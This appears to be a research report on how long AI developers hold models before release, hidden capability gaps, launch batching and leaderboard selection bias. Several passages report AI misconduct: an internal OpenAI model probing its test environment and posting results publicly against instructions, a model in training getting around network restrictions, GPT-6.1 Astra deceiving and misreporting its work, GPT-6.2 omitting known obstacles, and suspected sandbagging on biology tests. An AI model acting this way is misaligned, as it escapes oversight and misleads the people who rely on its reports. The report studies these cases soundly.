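### From GPT-4o to o1-preview

OpenAI released its previous main model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, four months before o1-preview. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* gives the two models ECI scores of 128 and 134, a gain of six points; in another edition of the table, the gain is about seven. The trend up to April 2024, 8 points a year, predicts a gain of 2.7 points in four months. The actual gain was more than twice that, so the release was an apparent jump relative to that trend. The faster trend that Epoch AI has measured since then predicts five points, which o1-preview only slightly exceeded. Nobody could have known in September 2024 that the faster trend was the right one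 to use.

People who followed every company saw a smaller step, because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 130 in June. o1-preview scored four points higher twelve weeks later.

The improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview was also very uneven across subjects. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4o scored 51% and o1-preview 82% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition mathematics problems. The scores were 6% and 31% on practice papers for a qualifying round of the US mathematics olympiad, and 49% and 50% on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. Human judges preferred GPT-4o for personal writing.

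Under the step formula, a long delay before release would have made o1 a smaller step, because a longer lag for the new model reduces the step. If o1-preview had been complete in November 2023, it would have been older than GPT-4o, unless OpenAI had also held GPT-4o for almost six months. An older model should be weaker if progress is steady and follows a single line.

The steady line doesn't fit here because OpenAI seems to have had two tracks of work, and GPT-4o came from the one without the new reasoning method. In terms of the formula, the company released a product some points below what its methods could have achieved, and then released the method. The number of points it held back in May depends on how well the reasoning models worked by then, which we can't determine from the Q* story.

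### o3: scores first, product later

With o3, the successor to o1, OpenAI reversed the usual order by announcing the model and its scores in December 2024, 117 days before releasing it in April 2025. In between, outsiders knew roughly how good OpenAI's best model was but could not use it, so the step in capability came about four months earlier for forecasters than for programmers.

Those 117 days are a minimum for the release lag only if customers received the version of o3 that OpenAI had tested in December. The shared name doesn't establish that the two were the same. OpenAI had published o1's scores in September while releasing a weaker model from the same series, and it used the name "GPT-4" for both the version that outside testers attacked in 2022 and the one it later sold. If OpenAI kept training o3 in the new year, the April snapshot could have been only weeks old when it was released,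 and the December scores would belong to a version that the public never used. Anyone plotting o3 would then need separate points for the two versions, one in December with the original scores and one in April with new measurements of the released model.

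## How long is the lag, and has it changed?

Developers announce when they release a model but seldom say when they finished training it. Among the best-documented cases since 2022, both dates are available only for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the rest, the evidence is indirect, such as the date outside testers first got access, or it concerns models that had not been released by late 2026. This limited evidence can be read as showing that companies held models for a long time in 2022 and 2023, released them quickly in 2024 and 2025, and began to hold some of them longer again in 2026, though some parts of this account have much better support than others.

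### The dates on record

OpenAI finished GPT-3.5 in early 2022 and was selling a version of it to software developers by 15 March, at most ten weeks later. It finished GPT-4's main training run that August and released the model seven months later.

In a late January 2025 essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago", which means between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, two to five months after that training, and an updated version under the same name in October, six to nine months after it. Amodei did not say which version he meant or whether "training" included post-training. He more likely meant the original, because Anthropic must have done at least some of the training for the update later.

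The newest training dates come from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR named the three recent unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in the order they finished training, according to The Indian Express. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed that METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models.

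Even if Model 2's training ended as late as 31 July, Anthropic had held the model for 97 days when METR published its report on 5 November. The company released other models in that time, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, when Model 2 was at least seven weeks old. METR's *Featured Research* gives the same date for its evaluation of Opus 5.5.

There are dates of internal use for OpenAI's 2026 models but none for the end of training. On 20 July OpenAI described an internal model, trained for long-running tasks, that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment. It then opened a public request on the code-sharing site GitHub, although it had been instructed to share the results on Slack. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) reports the incident, along with cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a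 stronger model it had not yet released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), but the timing alone doesn't establish that Astra was either of the unreleased models. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models.

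| Model | First date | Second date | Time between | Who gives the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Training ends, early 2022 | On sale to developers, 15 March 2022 | 10 weeks at most | OpenAI; a forum post of the time |
| GPT-4 | Main training run ends, August 2022 | General release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, late January to late April 2024 | General release, June 2024 | About 2 to 5 months | Amodei, for the training |
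| o3 | Scores announced, 20 December 2024 | General release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal deployment, early 2026 | Test results published, April 2026 | About 1 month | Buck and Anders |
| OpenAI's long-task model | In internal use by 20 July 2026 | No known release | Unknown | OpenAI, in Ta Nea |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training ends, July 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | 97 to 127 days so far | METR, in The Indian Express |
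| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training ends, August to September 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | 36 to 96 days so far | METR, in The Indian Express |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training ends, September to October 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | 5 to 65 days so far | METR, in The Indian Express |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back by 18 November 2026 | No known release | Unknown | OpenAI, in Infobae |

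The table leaves out o1, because the ten months that people quote for it start with a newspaper story about a research project.

Even the rows that begin at the end of training may not measure the same interval. GPT-4's row very probably starts at the end of pretraining. If the dates for Anthropic's three models do too, Model 2 is not unusual so far, because GPT-4 was also unreleased at the same age and was released almost four months later.

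### How long outside testers had

Dates are easier to find for outside testing, because system cards and testers' reports often include them. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* covers the most models of any list in this area, but miclchen compiled it with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some of the entries against the original sources. The testers include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

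| Model | Tester | Time for testing | From first access to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Not stated | About 10 weeks |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | 9 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Not stated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | Not stated |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Not stated |
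| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Less than a week | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Not stated | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 4 weeks at most |

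The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI's system card, which counts 15 days, and from METR, which counts three weeks.

A testing window is only a lower bound on how long a company has had a model. Before testing starts, the developer has to train a version worth testing, try it out and arrange access. After testing ends, the developer may wait for the results, fix problems or choose a launch date. If METR had GPT-4.5 for seven days, OpenAI had it for at least that long, but could have had it for two weeks or six months.

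The length of outside testing can be a very loose lower bound on the lag. METR tested o3 for at most three weeks, less than a fifth of the 117 days between OpenAI's announcement of the model and its scores and the model's release. Some outside evaluations set no bound, because their results come out long after the release and don't show when testing began. METR dates its report on GPT-4o to August 2024, almost three months after that model came out, and its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the end of October, four months after that model's release.

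Testers also often receive a version that customers never use. METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the release on 5 February. If Anthropic sent each checkpoint as soon as it was ready, the released version was at most ten days old. The testing window then shows how long the company had a model of roughly that ability. The release lag is counted from the released snapshot, so it could be shorter.

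Shorter testing windows therefore don't show that lags are shorter, since a company under pressure can give testers less time. Transformer's *Going in blind* reported that Opus 4.6 came out within an hour of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Anthropic may have had a nearly finished Opus 4.6 for weeks or for months when it was released.

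Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. GPT-5 is the only recent model on miclchen's list with a documented access period that long, and it is unclear whether METR kept its access until release day. If a company gave testers the final version for the full 20 business days, its release lag would be at least about four weeks.

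Testing a model establishes that it existed by a certain date, even if the company has no release planned and never sells it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of its joint assessment of four companies' best internal models, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Several rounds would give minimum lags for companies that publish no training dates, if outsiders could match the names of the tested models to later releases.

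### Buck Shlegeris's crystal ball

Buck Shlegeris, lead writer of the Redwood Research essay that put o1's secrecy at ten months, has used a thought experiment to estimate how far ahead insiders are. He imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn n months later, and asked what n would make the two equally useful for helping AI go well. His median guess in 2026 was 2.5 months. The company staff he asked had a similar median view, but he did not run a proper survey and says he isn't very sure of the figure.

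Shlegeris's estimate covers much more than the capabilities of unreleased models. He thinks the most important private knowledge concerns safety work: how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how people inside react to it. He ranks capabilities second and advances in algorithms and model design last, because he doubts that companies have many secrets there that matter for safety. He constantly hears industry rumours and talks to company researchers, so a less well-connected person would gain more than 2.5 months from the same job. An employee, however, learns only one company's secrets.

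Shlegeris doubts that insiders now learn about model capabilities much sooner than outsiders do. He writes that companies tend to release models "fairly quickly after they finish training and evaluations", which he attributes largely to competition. In his view, OpenAI's lead has shrunk so much since ChatGPT that the company probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more. This is plausible because the median stay at the top of the ECI has been about seven weeks since GPT-4 lost the lead, so a company that waited seven months would risk releasing a model that rivals had already passed.

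Shlegeris and Amodei could both be right about the lag, because they measure it from different points. Shlegeris counts from the end of evaluations. Amodei's remark about Claude 3.5 Sonnet implies a delay of two to five months at a time of fierce competition, but he counted from training, perhaps only from pretraining. Anthropic could have spent most of those months on post-training and tests and then released the model within days. A forecaster who wants to know when the capability first existed should use a date like Amodei's.

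The public can also learn about a model long before they can use it. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) reported that Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after it began using the model internally, but offered access only to selected companies. Employees therefore knew what the model could do about a month before the public did, although the release lag was still growing.

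Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term and to grow later if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its AI systems speed up its research. A company with a safe lead would have less reason to release its best model.

### What Axios reported in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the companies, according to Business Today. Some employees believed the newest models were too dangerous to release, and the debate included whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or stop training new ones. Infobae noted that neither company had announced that it would stop releasing models.

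In reply, Anthropic's spokesperson argued that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safer, and said that Anthropic might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither spokesperson quantified the difference between the internal and public models.

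Stronger unreleased models almost certainly existed, since METR had seen scores for some of Anthropic's and OpenAI had itself written about holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. How much stronger they were is less certain, because the sources are anonymous, and people alarmed by a model may be more willing to talk to a reporter than colleagues who find it unremarkable. Axios reported that one of Anthropic's mathematicians had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of a Claude model that the public could not use. It also reported that an internal OpenAI model had helped to prove results for hundreds of other problems. These are signs of great strength in mathematics, but the gap between unreleased and released models could be much smaller in other kinds of work.

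A large capability gap between internal and public models doesn't by itself imply a long lag. Suppose the best internal model is ten ECI points ahead of the best public one. That gap represents eight months of research at 15 points a year, but only four at twice that pace. Telling these cases apart requires knowing when the companies finished the models, which a description like "far more capable" doesn't include.

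### Long, short and long again?

The claim that lags were long in 2022 and 2023 depends almost entirely on GPT-4. GPT-3.5, from the same company and the same year, was on sale within ten weeks. Even GPT-4's seven-month lag starts at the end of its main training run, and the version customers received was probably at most three and a half months old.

There is little evidence that lags were short in 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lag of two to five months was shorter than GPT-4's seven, if Amodei and OpenAI were counting from the same stage. But almost four months passed between o3's scores and its release. Nearly all the other evidence from those years consists of testing windows, which give only a minimum for the lag and so can't show that it was short. Shlegeris argues that competition gives companies a reason to move faster, and he knows many people who work at them, but he doesn't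 list training dates.

Apollo's two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 are more direct evidence of haste, because they suggest that Anthropic was still changing the model less than two weeks before launch. But GPT-4's launch version may have been just as new.

For 2026, minimums are more useful, because a minimum can show that a lag was long. Model 2's lag is at least 97 days, which is already more than the lower end of the range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic finished post-training Model 2 in July, then by early November the model was nearly as old as the launch version of GPT-4 could have been at release. If July was instead the end of pretraining, Model 2 would have to stay unreleased until February 2027 to match GPT-4. Together, Model 2, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra are fair evidence that two companies held some models longer in 2026. They did not do so with every model, since they released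 Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra over the same months.

Three released models with training dates, from two companies, are too few to establish a trend. The supposed fall in the lag is based on comparing GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training date is uncertain by three months. The evidence for the supposed rise comes mostly from Anthropic, where METR happened to look. The only Google entry on miclchen's list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside testers had for "a number of weeks" in early 2024.

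Counting only released models would also make recent lags look too short. On 24 November 2026, any public model that had finished training since 1 September had a lag of less than three months, because no more time than that had passed. Including unreleased models causes a different problem, because some will never come out. The model that METR calls Unreleased 2022 had gone unreleased for at least 46 months by November 2026, and including it would make an average lag meaningless.

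Even if the lag in months has not changed, more progress may now happen during it. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had been 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, 97 days of research produce as much progress as about six months did before. If Anthropic had released Model 2 on 5 November, its internal research would still have been about that far ahead of the public.

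## Why do developers hold models back and release them in batches?

Companies rarely explain why they haven't released a particular model, but OpenAI did so for GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 it cancelled the model's planned launch and publicly gave its reasons. It released a successor seven weeks later, so outsiders can compare its stated reasons with its later actions.

### A launch cancelled after safety tests

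OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September it said it had dropped the plan because the model fell short of its safety and alignment standards in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Alignment means, roughly, how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking first. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the press reports did not identify.

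Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. The new model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But a model that keeps going may also do so when it should stop and ask for permission. If the same training produces both behaviors, the versions that fail safety tests will often be the more capable ones, and holding them back will widen the gap between internal and released models.

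*OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) gives the same explanation as OpenAI, citing the New York Times. There is some reason to believe it, since OpenAI gave up a major launch and let the bad news come out a day before its annual developer conference. But a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have made the same decision.

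The successor makes OpenAI's standard look less clear-cut. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this behaviour, headed "Blocker Deception". The behaviour resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The new models may have had a much milder form, but that is hard to judge without GPT-6.1's scores.

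Shelving GPT-6.1 meant the public saw one step instead of two. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days apart. The trend of 15 ECI points a year implies a rise of about three points over that gap, which is too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the scores. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, and describes the new model as extremely impressive from some angles and disappointingly similar to past models from others.

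OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable models that autumn. On 20 September a different model, still in training, had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Outsiders see no new model whether a company pauses training or shelves a model. But if the company shelves a model and continues its research, the hidden gap keeps growing, and the next release can include all the progress made in the meantime. A training pause leaves less progress to release, so a forecaster who expects a large catch-up step after every quiet period will be wrong about the pauses.

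### Scarce chips and fear of copying

Serving a model to customers takes chips that a company could use to run experiments. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and found this reason for keeping models private in ten of their transcripts. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries. At that rate, selling access to the model would be a poor use of the chips unless customers paid a great deal for it.

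When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman wrote on X that the model was giant and expensive and that the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run it. Subscribers to the most expensive plan got access immediately, while those on the next plan down waited about a week. Software developers paid 30 times as much per unit of input as they did for GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew the model from its programming interface that July.

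The shortage therefore added only days to GPT-4.5's release lag, and the cost mattered more. Another company might have kept such a model private and sold only a smaller one, and outsiders could not have inferred from the smaller model's short lag that the larger one existed.

The risk that rivals would distil a model came up as a reason for secrecy in six of the transcripts, along with the wider fear that capabilities would spread to people who might misuse them. OpenAI hid o1's written reasoning from users in 2024, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and strengthened its defences against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2. It still released both models. These precautions are good evidence that the company worries about copying, but they don't show that the worry has lengthened any lag.

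### Keeping a model for research

A developer may gain more from using a model to speed up its own AI research than from selling it, especially if selling it would also speed up rivals. This was the most common argument for secrecy in the interviews, appearing in 12 of the 25 transcripts. Kwon and Casper add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model can be more useful inside the company than outside it. Unlike customers, staff can use versions trained to comply with any request, and they can let a model read the company's private code or start training runs.

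Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question, ten expected such models to stay internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Three of those six thought it would vary by company. A looser prediction had more support, with 17 of the 25 researchers expecting systems with advanced coding or research skills to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who agreed to an hour-long interview about self-improving AI may take the idea more seriously than those who declined. The team also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviewees disagreed about the incentives. Financial pressure to release came up in ten transcripts, and the founder of a start-up thought that people overestimate the chance of secrecy because AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". The possibility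 that governments might stop companies from keeping such systems to themselves came up in seven.

So far, OpenAI has released at least one such model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It was the first model released to outside customers that the company classed as "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that level as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The release counts against the prediction of secrecy, but not decisively, because it doesn't show how many models had reached that level inside the company, or when.

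OpenAI's staff also used GPT-6.2 internally. Months of private use can speed up research while lengthening the release lag, which may then hide the speed-up from the public.

### Rivals and investors

Commentators often link launch dates to business events. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. AFP's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025) presented the GPT-5.2 launch as a move to compete with Google. OpenAI gave no such reason for GPT-6.2. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is about better professional work, coding and computer use at a lower cost.

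A launch close to a rival's release or funding round is weak evidence of deliberate timing, because the leading companies now release models and raise money so often that almost any date is close to one of these events. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other, or for a series of releases in November 2024. Google took first place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, on November 14, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th, and regained it with another version on the 21st. Training a new model takes longer than a day, so Google must have had the second version nearly ready.

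Even when companies do time a launch this way, it has little effect on the size of the capability jump. Moving a launch by two weeks changes the jump by about 0.6 ECI points at the usual rate of progress. Competition and the need for money matter more over longer periods, when they mostly push companies to release sooner.

### Many changes on one day

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It came a little under two months after the company's previous family of models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Choosing a new generation number is both a marketing and a technical decision, and a launch usually includes more than new weights.

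With Astra, OpenAI also updated the Codex harness, the software through which the model operates a computer. It reported that the new model and harness together made tasks 1.9 times as fast. In a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. This speed-up is also about 1.9 times, so the benchmark result may include the new harness too. If so, some of the speed-up comes from software that OpenAI could have given to users of the older model.

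One launch can combine a new base model, a longer round of reinforcement learning, better tools and a redesigned product. A stronger base model tends to raise scores on almost everything, while reinforcement learning often helps most in mathematics and programming. Tools help with tasks that involve searching or running code. If a developer released these improvements a month apart, testers could measure the effect of each. Released together, they raise many benchmark scores on the same day, which looks like a single breakthrough.

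The cause of a gain matters for forecasting because the total score doesn't show how soon a similar gain could follow. Suppose a release gains five ECI points. If four of them came from a new base model, the next such gain may have to wait for another large and expensive training run. If four came from reinforcement learning on the old base model, the company may be able to repeat the process within weeks.

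Batching can simply save effort, since every release needs its own tests, documentation and customer support. Customers also want versions that stay the same for a while, because an update can break the products they have built on a model. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems don't face this pressure, so a company can keep retraining them and connecting them to other systems. Developers may therefore divide models into numbered versions mainly for the public's benefit.

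Outsiders can sometimes isolate the effects of some of the changes in a batch. Anyone who can run both the old and the new model in the same harness can measure the change in the model alone. Uneven results can also help show what changed. In thezvi's account of the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, scores rose enormously on a task that involves making a small language model train faster, while OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed a slight decline and one outside tester found no improvement in cyber skills. A uniformly better base model would be unlikely to produce that pattern. But thezvi suspects that Astra recognised the biology tests as tests and held back, in which case some of the unevenness comes from the measurement.

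### The checkpoints between releases

Some developers publish intermediate versions of their models. In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released 154 checkpoints for each of the models in its Pythia series, starting with the untrained network. The Allen Institute for AI, another non-profit, published checkpoints from the main stages of training, including post-training, for Olmo 3, which it released in November 2025 along with the training data and code.

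Anyone can run a benchmark on these checkpoints and plot how an ability developed during training. Developers usually release a whole series in one batch, so the public can trace this development only afterwards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish such a series for their leading models. An outsider who sees GPT-6 Astra followed by GPT-6.2 Astra has only two points to plot, and knows that GPT-6.1 came between them only because OpenAI had planned to sell it.

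Closed companies have understandable reasons to withhold checkpoints. The weights would give rivals a nearly finished model, and an early checkpoint may lack the training that makes the final version refuse dangerous requests. These objections are weaker against publishing only a list of dates and scores. Open projects can't supply the missing information, because their models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones and show how ability grows during a training run, not how far companies' internal models are ahead of their released ones.

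### Publishing the best of many variants

Near the end of development, a company often has several candidate models of similar quality and has to choose one. It can first test them on the public through Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies were testing many private variants there and publishing only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

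One of the Llama 4 models, Maverick, then rose to second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. A press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, gives a likely explanation: the version on the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one users had. The public therefore did not get the full jump in capability that the leaderboard recorded.

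Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a step even if all the variants are equally good. Each score includes some luck, because it depends on which visitors voted and what they asked. If the luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

expected best score = true score + σ × c(N)

where N is the number of variants and c(N) grows slowly with it: 0 for one variant, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With a σ of 10 points, a company that tests one variant of its old model and 27 of its new one would see a gain of 20 points with no improvement at all. If it had also tested ten variants of the old model, the false gain would be less than five points. As with the release lag, a constant habit of selection does not distort the steps. A change in the habit does.

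The researchers tried this on the real leaderboard with models from Cohere. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In their simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It also argued that the identical copies' scores differed only by ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped, and that the 100-point gain depended on an amount of variation the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena estimated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after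 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead wins just under 52% of head-to-head votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

LMArena is right that luck fades as new votes accumulate, and its objection to the 100-point figure is strong. But the overlapping margins do not rule out selection bias, because a company that publishes the highest of many scores benefits from the noise in them. Willison thought the operators' first replies, on Twitter, had missed the most interesting point, that companies could hide their unsuccessful variants. More votes will not correct for a company picking the variant whose chatty style visitors like. That variant will keep its high score because it really is better at winning votes, but it may be no better at mathematics or programming.

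LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes came in after the release. Readers would see this warning about luck when a launch gets most of its attention, but they would not see how the unpublished variants had scored. Those scores would show whether the company had made a general advance or had one good result among 27 variants.

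### The argument for releasing in small steps

OpenAI's stated policy is iterative deployment, which it has argued for since early 2023. This means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems, instead of saving up progress, so that people and governments have time to understand each one and adapt. The company also expects to learn from how people use and misuse a weaker model before it releases a stronger one. Altman's worry about "shock updates" in 2024 came from the same idea. In the step formula, the policy calls for short release intervals and few skipped versions.

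One objection is that every release also gives rivals a new model to try to match. Before GPT-4's launch, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity might affect the race between companies. According to the system card, they predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 anyway. The forecast was only a judgement, and nobody can check what the delay would have done, but OpenAI did know of an argument for larger, later releases.

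The other objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release, however small the improvement over the last one. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that misuse, economic disruption or an unsafe race might make it change its approach. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was a limited example, and in April 2026 Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies. A developer can therefore cite safety both for releasing a model early, so that society can adjust, and for keeping it private. Knowing that a company takes safety seriously is not enough to predict how long its lag will be.

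## Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump in capability?

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour check prompted by early signs in training that it would be unusually capable. In late March a leak revealed the model's existence and its place in a new tier, called Capybara, above the company's Opus models. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

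The public first got access to a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that launch describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. The chosen organisations had a Mythos-class model 63 days before the public did, and Anthropic's staff had one 105 days before.

The finished version of Mythos Preview was almost certainly less than 42 days old when Anthropic announced it, because the version staff received in February was unfinished. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* shows that the April version was much stronger at cybersecurity than an early internal checkpoint.

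### The bend in Anthropic's index

In the system card, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. It also introduced the AECI to track the pace of such improvements. The AECI uses the same statistics as Epoch AI's public index but draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and about 300 models. Points in this section are AECI points unless noted otherwise.

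Anthropic looked for a change of pace among the Claude models that had set a new company record. It fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen model in this group and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

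The two ratios differ because they measure the same jump over different lengths of time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6, so a one-point error in either score changes the yearly rate by six points. Starting from Opus 4.5 extends the period to 134 days, and the same error then changes the rate by less than three points. Neither ratio is a good forecast, and Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

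The height of the jump is a steadier measure than its slope. Anthropic reported the height in the system card for Opus 4.7, a model it released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. A line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is within the normal error.

If Opus 4.6 was on the line, Mythos Preview scored about 8.1 points higher than Opus 4.6. This agrees with readers' estimate from Anthropic's chart of a rise of about eight points, from roughly 153 to 161. The rate of 67.4 points a year fits less well because it would add 11 points in 61 days. Anthropic may have used a different date for the model in that calculation, or revised the scores afterwards.

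These figures also give an estimate of Anthropic's hidden gap. When Opus 4.7 came out, it was about 4.5 points behind Mythos Preview, or about four months of progress at the old pace. The gap was larger if Anthropic already had a model better than Mythos Preview.

Anthropic warned that the error bars on Mythos Preview's score were large because few of its benchmarks were hard enough to test the model properly. It calculated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks each time. They therefore reflect how much the score depends on individual benchmarks within Anthropic's collection, but not how much it would change with another company's collection. Anthropic named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

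Some of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills can be read without the index. The table gives the results for three successive models.

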